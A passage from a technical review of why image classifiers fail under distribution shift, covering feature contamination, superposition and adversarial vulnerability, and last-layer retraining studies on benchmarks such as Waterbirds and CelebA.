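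Zhang and colleagues argue that spurious correlations cannot explain the gap, because a correlation in the teacher's outputs should hurt both teacher and student. But a student can acquire correlations of its own. Suppose one of the teacher's outputs responds to the bird and not the water. If water accompanies waterbirds in 95% of the training pictures, the student can approximate that output by detecting water. It will fail on a new background where the teacher succeeds.

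They also considered whether CLIP had already seen pictures like those in the test sets. They cite evidence against this explanation from Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that CLIP kept much of its robustness when such pictures were removed from its training data. The student, however, trained only on ImageNet, which consists almost entirely of photographs, so it never had a target for a sketch. Many different networks could match the teacher on photographs but not on sketches. The experiment shows that training a network to match good targets on familiar data does not make it robust. It does not explain why training produces a fragile network. To study that question, Zhang and colleagues used a network small enough to analyse exactly.

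### How a neuron picks up an irrelevant background

Their mathematical model has two classes, which we can call waterbirds (y = +1) and landbirds (y = −1), in equal numbers. Every picture is a sum of features. Each feature has its own direction, at right angles to all the others, and a strength between 0 and 1 that varies independently from picture to picture:

picture = y × (sum of core features) + (sum of background features)

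A core feature therefore points one way for waterbirds and the opposite way for landbirds. A background feature, such as blue sky, points the same way for both and is equally strong behind both on average. The network has no spurious correlation to exploit, and the core features are enough to predict every label. Core and background features also do not overlap in the input, so the network does not have to disentangle them.

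The network has one hidden layer of m neurons:

score = a₁ReLU(w₁ · picture) + … + aₘReLU(wₘ · picture)

Each output weight a is set at random to +1/m or −1/m and then fixed, while training changes only the incoming weights w. There are enough neurons to represent every feature separately, so superposition is unnecessary.

Consider a neuron with a positive output weight, whose activity counts as evidence for a waterbird. A training picture changes its incoming weights only if the neuron is active on that picture and the network's loss on it is not yet zero. A waterbird picture then adds a small multiple of itself to the weights, and a landbird picture subtracts a small multiple of itself. For core features, the two changes reinforce each other, because subtracting a landbird's reversed features has the same effect as adding a waterbird's. For the sky, they oppose each other. While most pictures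 still have some loss, the average push towards the sky is proportional to

average of (y × active × sky strength),

where "active" is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 otherwise.

If the neuron were active equally often on both classes, the two changes would cancel. But random starting weights make some neurons slightly more active on waterbirds. Each training step strengthens the waterbird direction of their core features, which makes these neurons more active on waterbirds and less active on landbirds. Zhang and colleagues proved that a fixed share of the neurons end up active on nearly all pictures of one class and almost none of the other. They call this activation asymmetry.

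Suppose a neuron has become active on 90% of waterbirds and 10% of landbirds, and the average strength of the sky is 0.5. If we ignore any further dependence of the neuron's activity on the sky, waterbirds add 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225 to the push towards the sky and landbirds subtract 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.025. The net push is 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.1) × 0.5 = 0.2. For a core feature of average strength 0.5, the two contributions add up to 0.25. The table shows how the two pushes change as the neuron becomes more selective.

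| Unit | Active on waterbirds | Active on landbirds | Push towards core feature | Push towards sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, not selective | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| ReLU, selective | 90% | 10% | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| ReLU, fully selective | 100% | 0% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Linear | always counts | always counts | 0.5 | 0 |

A fully selective neuron learns the sky as fast as it learns the bird, because only waterbird pictures affect its weights and both features always have positive strength in those pictures. Landbird pictures could have cancelled the push towards the sky, but they no longer activate the neuron. A linear unit has no activation cut-off, so every picture affects its weights and the net push towards the sky is zero. Zhang and colleagues proved that in a linear network of the same shape, the weights on background features stay close to their tiny starting values.

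Neurons with negative output weights also learn to respond to the sky. Landbird pictures strengthen this response and waterbird pictures weaken it, but these neurons are active mainly on landbirds, so the response grows overall. The sky therefore increases the activity of whichever neurons the bird has activated. During training this does no harm and even increases the classifier's confidence in correct answers.

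The damage appears when the background changes. In the model's shifted data, every background feature has a strength between −1 and 0, while the core features stay the same. For example, a waterbird neuron might have grown weights of 1 for the core feature and 0.8 for the sky, in the same ratio as the pushes at 90% and 10%. In training, an average waterbird gives it 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.9. With the sky reversed, the same bird gives it 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. A less distinct waterbird, with a core strength of 0.3, gives −0.1, which the ReLU turns into 0. The matching landbird neuron, with weights of −1 and 0.8, also outputs 0 for this picture. Both neurons output 0 for an equally indistinct landbird with the sky reversed, so the final layer receives the same input for both birds, as in the earlier example of a single mixed neuron. A second neuron with the opposite background weight solved the problem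 there, but training here always pushes the selective neurons of both classes towards the sky.

According to the main theorem, after enough training the loss on familiar data approaches zero, but the loss on shifted data does not. The theorem is about loss, which can stay high even when the classifier still labels many images correctly by a small margin.

In simulations with 32 core features, 32 background features and 256 neurons, ReLU networks had a small loss on familiar data and a large one on shifted data, while linear networks did well on both. Zhang and colleagues then relaxed several assumptions. They trained both layers, made the relation between core features and label non-linear, and tried three other activation functions. The networks learned background features every time, so the effect does not depend on frozen output weights. They also learned them when trained to output the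 strengths of the core features instead of a label. This is a small-scale version of the distillation experiment, since the student learns the background even from a perfect target that contains none.

### Looking for contamination in deep networks

The shift in the theory is unusually severe. It reverses every background feature at once, whereas a new photograph normally replaces some background features with others. If the sky merely disappeared, the average waterbird in the worked example would still give its neuron 0.5, and the indistinct one 0.3, both above zero. In a deep ReLU network, the activities that one layer passes to the next cannot be negative, so a positive average in training is realistic, but a complete reversal is much less so. The mechanism could still cause errors under a milder shift, especially with many similar classes, where a weaker activity may be enough to make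 the classifier choose another class, but the theorem does not establish how many errors would occur.

Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of the mechanism in the deep networks of their distillation experiment. They first measured how often neurons were active on each ImageNet class. In the trained networks, activation rates were near zero for most classes and high for a few, as the theory predicts. But the same asymmetry was present before training in the later blocks of the ResNet-50 and in every block of the vision transformer, so it is not evidence of what training did in those blocks. They also measured neuron selectivity, which compares a neuron's average activity on the class that excites it most with its average over all classes. Selectivity was considerably higher in distilled networks than in random ones, and it dropped on shifted data. The drop fits the account in which a new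 background suppresses neurons that should respond to the object, but it would also fit neurons that detect the object cleanly in photographs and fail to detect it in a sketch.

They also drew heatmaps showing which parts of a picture contributed most to the prediction. For a distilled ResNet-50, the object dominated on familiar pictures and contributed less on shifted ones. The same happened when they changed only a picture's style. These comparisons are visual, and they don't show why the object contributed less.

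The most direct test used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. Zhang and colleagues added a brick-red border, unrelated to the label, to the training pictures and trained a 32-layer network on them. Images generated to excite the units of layer 31 contained noticeably more red than those from a network trained on the original pictures. This supports the claim that a deep network learns backgrounds that do not help it classify images. Both networks had undergone adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand small malicious changes to its input, because the visualisation method required it. The test compared how the features looked and did not measure how much accuracy the network would lose if the border changed.

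No result from the deep networks shows that contamination itself causes the drop in accuracy. To test this, researchers would have to remove the background from the neurons during training, change nothing else, and see whether accuracy drops less. Zhang and colleagues suggest restricting each weight update to the directions of the core features, but they note that nobody knows how to find those directions without being told which features are core.

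### Does pretraining undo the mixing?

If ordinary training contaminates neurons, it is puzzling that CLIP, also a non-linear network, performs so much better under distribution shift than its students. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that pretraining on sufficiently diverse data "linearizes" irrelevant features rather than removing them. By this they mean that the network represents object and background as directions that add together, so a change in the background does not affect the reading of the object.

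Their evidence comes from PACS, a dataset of seven kinds of object in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They fitted a linear classifier to CLIP's outputs on the first three styles and compared it with a ResNet-50 trained directly on the same pictures. On sketches, the CLIP version of ResNet-50 was 85.7% accurate and the ordinary one 76.5%. They then trained linear classifiers to identify the style instead of the object. These misclassified 0.19% of pictures with CLIP and 1.02% with the ordinary network. The difference is in the predicted direction, but it is less than one percentage point, and the classifier still identified the style correctly 99% of the time with the ordinary network. This is weak support for a mechanism that should explain nine points of accuracy.

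A later theoretical result gives the conjecture more substance. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, asked what a network's outputs must look like if linear classifiers are to recognise familiar concepts in combinations absent from their training data. They considered concepts with two values each, such as waterbird or landbird and water or land. They required that classifiers trained on any suitable selection of combinations be correct on all the others, and also assign the same probabilities to every answer. Under standard training, this is possible only if the output for each picture is a sum of one vector per concept:

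output = (vector for the bird) + (vector for the background)

Switching the background from land to water must therefore move the output by the same amount in the same direction for either bird. That direction must also be at right angles to the one that separates the birds. Conversely, outputs with this structure allow such classifiers to generalise. The rule concerns directions, so a layer can satisfy it even if every neuron is mixed, like the rotated pair in the earlier toy example.

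Uselis and colleagues then measured how closely real networks come to this ideal. They tested versions of CLIP, SigLIP and DINO on synthetic and controlled pictures in which concepts such as shape, colour and position vary independently. Sums of one vector per concept explained about 40–60% of the relevant variation in the outputs, compared with 12–42% for a random baseline. Directions belonging to different concepts had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1, where 0 means a right angle, compared with 0.32 in a randomly initialised network. They also trained linear classifiers on a tenth of the concept combinations and tested them on unseen ones. The classifiers were more accurate for networks with more additive outputs.

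The conjecture would predict this pattern, but it is a correlation across networks that also differ in size, data and training method. A generally better network might be both more additive and more accurate. Uselis and colleagues also did not vary the diversity of the pretraining data, the conjectured cause.

If the conjecture is right, it also means the first view applies to fewer networks. Contamination would explain the failures of networks trained from scratch on a limited dataset. In a well-pretrained network, object and background would remain separable, so the errors would have to come from elsewhere, such as the weights of the final layer.

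### Interference and attacks

Superposition is a different way for features to mix, because it begins with a shortage of dimensions. The reading of a feature is the sum of its own activity and contributions from all the other active features:

reading of feature j = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over every other feature i

Here a is a feature's activity and v is its direction, with length 1. The product vᵢ · vⱼ is zero when the directions are at right angles and grows as they get closer. Uselis and colleagues proved that linear classifiers can read k concepts correctly in every possible combination only if the layer has at least k dimensions. If a layer holds more concepts than dimensions, linear classifiers must therefore misread some combinations. Training can confine these errors to combinations that are rare in the training data, but a distribution shift may then make those combinations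 common.

Researchers have studied this danger mainly through adversarial examples, which are inputs changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network err. Elhage and colleagues suggested that attackers exploit superposition by slightly activating many features that all interfere with the same target. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this idea on 30 small networks trained to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. They varied how often each feature was present from network to network, because rarer features lead to more superposition. They then changed each input by up to a tenth of its average size, in the direction that did the most damage. Networks with more features per dimension were generally more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dipped where features settled into pairs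 of opposite directions.

In a test of the reverse effect, adversarial training made the networks more robust and lowered the number of features per dimension. In one comparison, features interfered about twice as much in an ordinary network as in a robust one.

Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition or measure it directly in a real classifier, the ResNet-18, so they trained sparse autoencoders on ImageNet networks with different amounts of adversarial training. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of the more robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis took as a sign of less superposition. They could think of no other explanation, but accept that this is evidence only that making a network more robust reduces superposition. It does not show that reducing superposition would make a real classifier robust.

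Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes an explanation for the link that makes the causal order less clear. In the same kind of small network, 30 features had strong signals and 70 had weak ones that an attack could easily overwhelm. Adversarial training removed exactly the 70 weak features. With fewer features to represent, the network needed less superposition. The robustness may therefore have come largely from giving up fragile features, and the drop in superposition may have been partly a side effect.

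Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence in the other direction in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, whose experiments first appeared in October 2025. The researchers built an artificial task in which a network must pick the class with the most evidence after squeezing all the evidence through a narrow layer. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the classes took directions at right angles, and all 1,000 attacks failed. When the researchers added classes without enlarging the layer, accuracy under attack fell steadily. The attacks also took the form predicted by the overlap between the classes, with a cosine similarity of 0.92–0.97 to the calculated optimum, where 1 means identical directions.

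They then inserted a narrow layer just before the final layer of vision transformers. An attack that changes "truck" to "car" also shifts the scores of other classes, such as "horse" and "ship", and they tested whether the overlap between the classes' weights predicts these side effects. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with two dimensions for the ten classes and 0.16 with ten dimensions. They found a similar pattern without an inserted layer when they strengthened weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. As the number of dimensions the network effectively used fell from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Interference therefore predicts the form of an attack very well in these transformers when dimensions are scarce. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but do not claim that it is necessary.

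A fourth set of experiments counts against any simple rule that more superposition makes a network more fragile. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) estimated how many features a layer represents from how evenly the units of a sparse autoencoder share the layer's activity. If 100 units share it equally, the estimate is 100, and less equal shares give a lower estimate. Dividing the estimate by the number of neurons gives the degree of superposition. If superposition caused vulnerability, adversarial training should always reduce superposition. But adversarial training raised the estimated number of features on two-class tasks, at most doubling the number, and lowered it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. Wider networks were more likely to gain features, and in a ResNet-18 the early layers lost features while the deepest gained up to four times as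 many.

Bereska and colleagues infer that a network with spare capacity can become robust by adding features, while a network without spare capacity has to drop some. This may explain why their results differ from those of Gorton and Lewis, whose ImageNet classifiers had to distinguish 1,000 classes and so presumably had little capacity to spare. But both groups rely on sparse autoencoders, whose output depends on their settings. Bereska and colleagues also leave open how superposition and robustness are causally related.

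Even a firm link between interference and attacks would not establish that interference causes errors on new backgrounds, because an attacker picks the most harmful combination of feature changes, while the changes caused by a new background are not picked to do harm. If 100 features each overlap with the bird feature by 0.05, half of them positively and half negatively, an attacker who changes each by 0.1 in the harmful direction shifts the bird reading by 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5. Changes of the same size in random directions would mostly cancel, and the typical shift would be about 0.05. Interference could matter much more under a natural shift if the overlaps were not random and training had systematically aligned each object with its usual background.

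### Overlap that helps until the correlation breaks

An experiment on text shows that training can produce such an alignment. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (March 2026), Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues point out that most work on superposition assumes that features occur independently. Interference is then noise, which a network keeps small or removes with a ReLU. To study realistic correlations, they trained a network to compress and reconstruct lists of which words appear in passages of Wikipedia. Each list covered the 10,000 most frequent words left after removing common ones such as prepositions, and the network had to compress it to, for example, 1,000 dimensions.

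Words that often occur together ended up with overlapping directions, and the interference between them improved the reconstruction. "December" contributes to the reading of "Christmas", and this contribution is usually correct when both words are in the passage. When a passage mentions every month, the months' contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel. In a more extreme case, the network could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" when given that word alone, but did much better when related words were present. Context improved the reconstruction in 81% of the test passages containing "Beatles". When the related words appear without "Beatles", the ReLU usually suppresses the false signal. This arrangement was more common when the compression was tight or when training included weight decay.

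Prieto and colleagues show that features can overlap because they constantly occur together. This matters for birds and backgrounds because superposition had seemed ill suited to such features.

A small calculation shows what could then go wrong. In the earlier toy example, B stands for the bird and W for the background, and each is +1 or −1. Suppose that both kinds of bird are equally common and that bird and background agree in 95% of pictures. If a linear network has to compress B and W into one dimension and reconstruct both as well as possible, it keeps their sum, and its reading of the bird becomes 0.5B + 0.5W. When bird and background agree, this equals B exactly, with half of the reading coming from the bird and half from helpful interference. For a waterbird on land or a landbird on water, the two halves cancel and the reading is 0, so the layer no longer distinguishes these two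 cases.

Prieto and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that when correlations in new data differ from those in training, interference will no longer align perfectly with the signal. They did not test how much harm this does. The claim that helpful overlap turns harmful in an image classifier is therefore an inference from the mathematics, and no experiment seems to have tested it directly yet.

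Another reason to doubt that the inference carries over is that the networks in the text experiment had to reconstruct every word, so they had to keep every frequent one, while a bird classifier only has to get the label right. With one dimension available and a clear view of the bird, it could keep B and discard W. Storing both would help if the bird were often hard to see, or if the classifier had learned its features on a broader task, as CLIP did from captions. A direct test would take classifiers that differ only in how much their bird and water directions overlap and compare them on images with changed backgrounds. This would require a way to set the amount of superposition in a real network, which Gorton and Lewis lacked for the ResNet-18.

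## Second view: the last layer weighs sound features wrongly

According to the second view, networks detect the bird well enough but give the background too much weight in the final layer, so last-layer retraining should fix the problem. This works very well on Waterbirds. But the networks in those experiments had already learned about birds from pretraining on ImageNet, and retraining only partly fixes the problem on some harder tasks.

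### Refitting one layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, first checked what a network learns about birds from ordinary training. They trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 further on Waterbirds. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on the usual test images and 93.7% on the same birds against plain grey. A network trained only on grey backgrounds reached 95.5% on the grey images, so the spurious correlation had reduced the first network's ability to recognise birds by less than two points. Even a network trained without any birds on the wrong background scored 94% on the grey images, compared with 38.4% on the usual ones.

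Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether a real background disturbs the detection of the bird, as it would if a ReLU had merged the two, because the grey images don't show this. They compared the network's scores for the bird alone, the background alone and the whole picture. The sum of the first two scores was close to the third. Bird and background evidently contributed to the score almost independently, so a new final layer might be able to keep one and drop the other.

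Kirichenko and colleagues' version of last-layer retraining, deep feature reweighting, starts with ordinary training on the full, skewed dataset. It then fits a new final layer from scratch to images drawn equally from all four groups. They repeated the fit on ten random balanced subsets and averaged the weights. On Waterbirds, they used about 500 validation images, while the last hidden layer has 2,048 neurons. With so many more weights than images, a classifier can easily fit chance patterns in the sample, so they added a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to exactly zero. The penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 87.7% to 92.9%.

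The main rival was GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimization), the method that Sagawa and colleagues introduced together with Waterbirds. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, to which the 56 waterbirds on land contribute very little. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, write GroupDRO's objective in a form equivalent to

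minimise over networks: the maximum over q of Σ q(g) × (average loss on group g)

The weights q(g) are non-negative and sum to 1. The maximum puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss, so training has to improve the network on whichever group is currently worst. In practice, the method gradually shifts weight towards high-loss groups during training. It needs a group label for every training image, whereas last-layer retraining needs them only for the small balanced set.

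Kirichenko and colleagues compared the methods on Waterbirds and CelebA. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs, only 1% of which show blond men, and the task is to recognise blond hair. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with averages weighted by each group's share of the training set.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
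|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9 | 98.1 | 46.9 | 95.3 |
| GroupDRO | 91.4 | 93.5 | 88.9 | 92.9 |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.9 | 94.2 | 88.3 | 91.3 |

Retraining more of the network on the same balanced images did not help. Refitting the last block of layers from scratch gave a worst-group accuracy of 90.7% on Waterbirds, and refitting every layer gave 35.6%. A few hundred images are enough to fit a final layer but not a whole network, so this comparison shows how little data the repair needs, but it doesn't show that the earlier layers can't be improved.

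### Better weights or better features?

GroupDRO trains every layer, so it might succeed by learning better features. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested this by taking networks trained ordinarily and networks trained with GroupDRO, and fitting a new final layer to each on the same balanced data. On Waterbirds, the refit raised the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training from 68.8% to 91.1%, while GroupDRO's went from 90.6% to 90.0%. GroupDRO's large advantage had therefore come from its final layer.

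The result held on six datasets, including satellite images, chest X-rays and text. None of the group-robust methods beat ordinary training by more than one or two points once both had their final layers retrained. On nearly every dataset, retraining did not improve the best GroupDRO networks, which suggests their final layers were already close to the best possible for their features.

Izmailov and colleagues found the same pattern in other training choices. Some networks lost worst-group accuracy late in training, but last-layer retraining restored it, so the core features must have survived. On CelebA, networks trained without weight decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy before retraining and the highest after it. But architecture and pretraining did affect the features. Across 78 models trained on Waterbirds, those with higher average accuracy also had higher worst-group accuracy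 after retraining, and the best reached 97.2%. Before retraining, the relation was much weaker, and many models with different average accuracies had a worst-group accuracy of around 20%. A better network may therefore have better core features that its original last layer does not use.

### Why networks learn the simpler feature first

These experiments show where the fault is but not why training produces it. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, studied an artificial task in which they could set the difficulty of each feature and the strength of the spurious correlation. Every input is a list of n numbers, each +1 or −1. The core feature is the product of c of these numbers, and it always equals the label. The spurious feature, or background, is the product of s different numbers, with s smaller than c. The remaining numbers are noise. Such a product, called a parity, is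 −1 if an odd number of its factors are −1, and +1 otherwise. Changing any one factor flips the result, so a network has to find the whole set, and longer products are harder to learn.

The correlation strength λ is the share of examples in which the background matches the label. It is 0.5 if the two are unrelated and would be 0.95 for Waterbirds.

At the start of training, whether a neuron with equal weights is active amounts to a majority vote over all n numbers. The vote correlates very slightly with each product, and this faint correlation gives training its first direction. Qiu and colleagues calculated how much more strongly training pushes on the numbers in each product than on the noise:

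background: (λ − ½) × (ξₛ₋₁ − ξₛ₊₁)

core: ½ × (ξ꜀₋₁ − ξ꜀₊₁)

Here ξₖ measures the correlation between the majority vote and a product of k numbers. In long lists, its size falls by a factor roughly proportional to n each time k rises by two, so the shorter product has a large advantage at the start of training. With 21 numbers, s = 4, c = 10 and λ = 0.9, the formulas give a push towards the background about 16 times as strong as the push towards the core feature. At λ = 0.5 the push towards the background vanishes, whereas feature contamination can occur without any correlation.

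Once the network has learned the background, it learns the core feature more slowly. With the standard cross-entropy loss, the push from each example is proportional to the remaining error, which is 1 minus the probability that the network gives to the correct label. A network that makes the best use of the background alone assigns a probability of λ to the label that the background suggests. Suppose λ is 0.95 and there are 100 examples:

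- On the 95 examples where background and label agree, the remaining error is 0.05 each, or 4.75 in total.
- On the five where they disagree, it is 0.95 each, which also makes 4.75.

The total push towards the core feature is therefore 9.5. Without a correlation, the network would start with a probability of 0.5 for every example, and the total would be 50. The ratio is 9.5/50 = 0.19. In general, the two groups contribute λ(1 − λ) each, compared with a total of ½ without the correlation, which gives the factor

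4 × λ × (1 − λ).

The factor is 0.96 at λ = 0.6, 0.64 at 0.8 and 0.04 at 0.99. In simulations with a two-layer network of 100 neurons, learning time changed little with the correlation until λ reached about 0.8, then rose sharply. With unlimited new examples, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly even at λ = 0.99. With a fixed dataset, slower learning also meant lower final accuracy.

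The derivation assumes that one part of the network has already made the best possible use of the background and that the rest still contributes almost nothing. Qiu and colleagues saw their networks split this way but did not prove that they must. Learning also doesn't always proceed in two stages. In another experiment, they used staircase features, which take the sign of a sum of increasingly long products (x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and so on). A network can learn such a feature step by step, as it might learn the parts of a real object. In this experiment, the network learned core and spurious features at the same time.

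### Why the background keeps its weight

One might expect the network to drop the background once it has learned a feature that is always right. To show why it doesn't, Qiu and colleagues treated the score as a sum of two contributions, γ꜀ from the core feature and γₛ from the background. The score for the correct label is γ꜀ + γₛ when the two agree and γ꜀ − γₛ when they conflict, so the average loss is

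loss = −λ log φ(γ꜀ + γₛ) − (1 − λ) log φ(γ꜀ − γₛ),

where φ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns a score into a probability.

At λ = 0.95, the loss is lowest at γₛ = 2.9 if the network has not learned the core feature. If γ꜀ has grown to 3, the best γₛ is still about 1.6. The network then labels every clear image correctly, with a score of 4.6 when the background matches and 1.4 when it doesn't. But if reeds hide part of a waterbird on land and the core feature contributes only 1, the score is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 and the network gets the label wrong. The best γₛ stays above 1.4 however large γ꜀ becomes, because the background makes the network more confident on 95% of the images and less confident on 5%, and cross-entropy keeps falling as confidence in a correct answer rises. On balanced data, where λ = 0.5, the best γₛ is zero.

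*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* cites related theories that also blame the loss.

According to this 2025 paper, cross-entropy favours classifiers that keep training examples as far as possible from the boundary between labels, and such classifiers use spurious features even when those features are sometimes wrong.

The neurons that detect the background tend to persist as well. Qiu and colleagues proved, under further assumptions, that training does not push these neurons towards the core feature once the rest of the network has learned it. In simulations, the background feature faded over time when λ was about 0.6, but remained at high λ, even with a penalty on large weights.

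Last-layer retraining increases the weight on core neurons relative to background neurons. In the parity task, the average final-layer weight was 1.53 for core neurons and 0.97 for background neurons, a ratio of 1.58. Retraining on balanced data reduced the weights to 0.57 and 0.01, a ratio of 57. Because 0.01 is rounded, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 38 to 115. In the staircase task, the ratio rose from 1.79 to 17. Retraining on the original, skewed data also raised the ratio in the parity task, but only to 3.56.

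### Who supplies the balanced data?

Building a balanced set requires knowing which background feature causes the errors and labeling it in every image. Kirichenko and colleagues reply that nearly all competing methods already use such labels to choose their training settings, and that the labels are better used to fit the classifier. The set can also be very small. Worst-group accuracy still reached 90.2% with balanced subsets of the Waterbirds training data, which can hold at most 4 × 56 = 224 images.

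Later work seemed to show that retraining the last layer helps even without balanced groups. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, first suspected that the layer benefits from images the network has not already fitted, but their measurements did not support this. They then varied the ratio of minority to majority images from 0.05 to 1, separately for the original training and for the retraining. Retraining gave significant gains only when its data were better balanced than the original training data, and it did harm when they were worse balanced. Its results were close to those of training the whole network on data with the same balance. On Waterbirds, the worst-group accuracies of the two methods had a correlation above 0.9.

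This makes the effect of retraining less puzzling but still supports the second view, since the same frozen features can produce a robust or a fragile classifier depending on the data used to train the final layer. It is harder to reconcile with the rise to 3.56 on skewed data. Qiu and colleagues report gains from such retraining with a strong penalty on the weights. Hill and colleagues used no explicit penalty, which may explain the difference.

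Hill and colleagues also explain how some methods work without group labels. Automatic feature reweighting weights each retraining image in proportion to e^(−γp), where p is the probability the original classifier gave the correct label and γ is a setting (unrelated to the γs above). At γ = 4, an image with p = 0.1 counts about 35 times as much as one with p = 0.99. Since the original classifier mostly fails on birds with the wrong background, this roughly balances the groups.

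Using a network's mistakes to find minority groups works best when the network learns the spurious feature well before the core one. Qiu and colleagues built a harder test in which each image combined a cat or dog, which set the label, with a truck or car as the spurious feature. They tested methods that select likely minority images from the behaviour of a partly trained network. They scored each selection by dividing the number of images in both the selected group and the true minority group by the number in either. This score stayed below 0.5, and training on the selected images did not improve worst-group accuracy.

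*HSFM* (Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues, 2026) uses mistakes differently. It freezes the features and selects the validation images with the highest loss in each class. It then adjusts the stored activities of a sample of training images so that a final layer trained on them does better on those validation images. The method needs no group labels, but it still uses data without the spurious correlation, because the Waterbirds validation set is balanced across backgrounds. *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) also starts from the finding that fragile models have learned core features, and tries to make a trained model rely less on the spurious ones.

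### What ImageNet had already taught the networks

The Waterbirds results may reflect ImageNet pretraining more than the effects of training on skewed data. Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet-50 that had not been trained on any Waterbirds images, fitted only a new final layer to the balanced data, and got a worst-group accuracy of 88.2%. Training the features on Waterbirds first raised this to 92.9%. For a larger network pretrained on ImageNet-22k, a bigger version of ImageNet that includes many of the same bird species, worst-group accuracy was 94.0% without that feature training and 94.3% with it. They warn against using Waterbirds as a main test of feature learning, especially with large-scale pretraining.

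Last-layer retraining fails on Waterbirds when the network has not been pretrained. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network from random weights, and retraining its last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 6.9% to 53.9%, barely better than guessing between two labels. They attribute this to Waterbirds having only 4,795 images, too few for a network to learn good features from scratch. On CelebA, which is much larger, retraining the last layer of a network that had no pretraining raised worst-group accuracy from 39.8% to 85.0%.

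Another test without ImageNet pretraining used coloured handwritten digits, with each of five labels linked to a colour. When the link held in 95% of the training images, retraining raised a small network's worst-group accuracy from 40.8% to 91.6%, compared with 94.5% for a network trained without the link. When the link held in 99.5% of the images, retraining raised it from 0% to 80.4%. Networks can therefore learn usable core features from skewed data alone, if they have enough data and the core feature is not too difficult. But digits are much easier to recognise than birds, and the Waterbirds result without pretraining gives no reason to expect the same from a small set of natural photographs.

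### What a new final layer cannot recover

Kirichenko and colleagues found a case where very little information about the core feature, the vehicle in a photograph, reached the final layer. They paired each photograph of a car or truck with a handwritten 0 or 1 and made the digit predict the label perfectly in training. After they retrained the final layer on balanced data, the network identified the vehicle about as accurately as a network trained on the digits alone and retrained the same way, which reached 61%. A network may not need the core feature to fit its training data when a very simple spurious feature predicts the label perfectly.

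In Qiu and colleagues' cat-and-dog test, where the correlation was 95%, retraining the last layer recovered about half of the lost accuracy. Converting their correlation scores into accuracies on balanced data gives 69% before retraining, 78% after it, and 85% for a network trained without the correlation. The remaining seven-point gap must come from the features or from the difficulty of fitting a last layer to limited data.

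Park and colleagues argue for changing the features themselves. Under their assumptions, worst-group error normally increases with

To compare how the final layer uses background and core features, we multiply its alignment with each feature's direction by the size of that direction, then subtract the core product from the background product.

The background direction is the average difference in activity between images of the same kind of bird on different backgrounds, and the core direction is the average difference between images of the two kinds of bird on the same background. Last-layer retraining can change only how the layer's weights align with these directions. Park and colleagues add a term to the training loss that also shrinks the background direction and enlarges the core one. Their method reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.2% on Waterbirds, compared with 78.6% for GroupDRO.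 They did not test last-layer retraining, but Kirichenko and colleagues obtained a slightly higher 92.9% with frozen features, though under different training settings. On this benchmark, there is little sign that changing the features improves worst-group accuracy beyond what retraining the last layer achieves.

*Deep Attention Reweighting* (Chew and Wang, 2026) challenges this view more directly. Convolutional networks usually end with global average pooling, which averages each detector's activity over all positions in the image. In a ResNet-50, this reduces 100,352 numbers to 2,048. Chew and Wang studied images that combine a photograph, which determines the label, with a handwritten digit that correlates with the label. Before pooling, many detectors responded to both the photograph and the digit, but usually at different positions. Pooling then mixed the two responses.

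To measure how much the final output depended on the photograph, they swapped the photograph for another and recorded how much the output changed, then did the same with the digit. If the changes were 8 and 2, for example, the photograph's share would be 80%. The table shows the photograph's average share for each kind of training.

| Training | Photograph's share of the effect |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no correlation | 95.6% |
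| Ordinary training, with correlation | 69.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | 81.6% |
| Last-layer retraining with an extra layer | 83.0% |
| Retraining of the last convolutional layer as well | 85.7% |
| Attention in place of average pooling | 95.2% |

The attention module learns which positions to emphasise in each image. Chew and Wang trained it together with the final layer on balanced data, and it almost eliminated the digit's influence, while ordinary last-layer retraining removed less than half of the excess. The extra layer and the retrained convolutional layer also made the classifier more flexible but helped much less, so the gain probably came from choosing positions.

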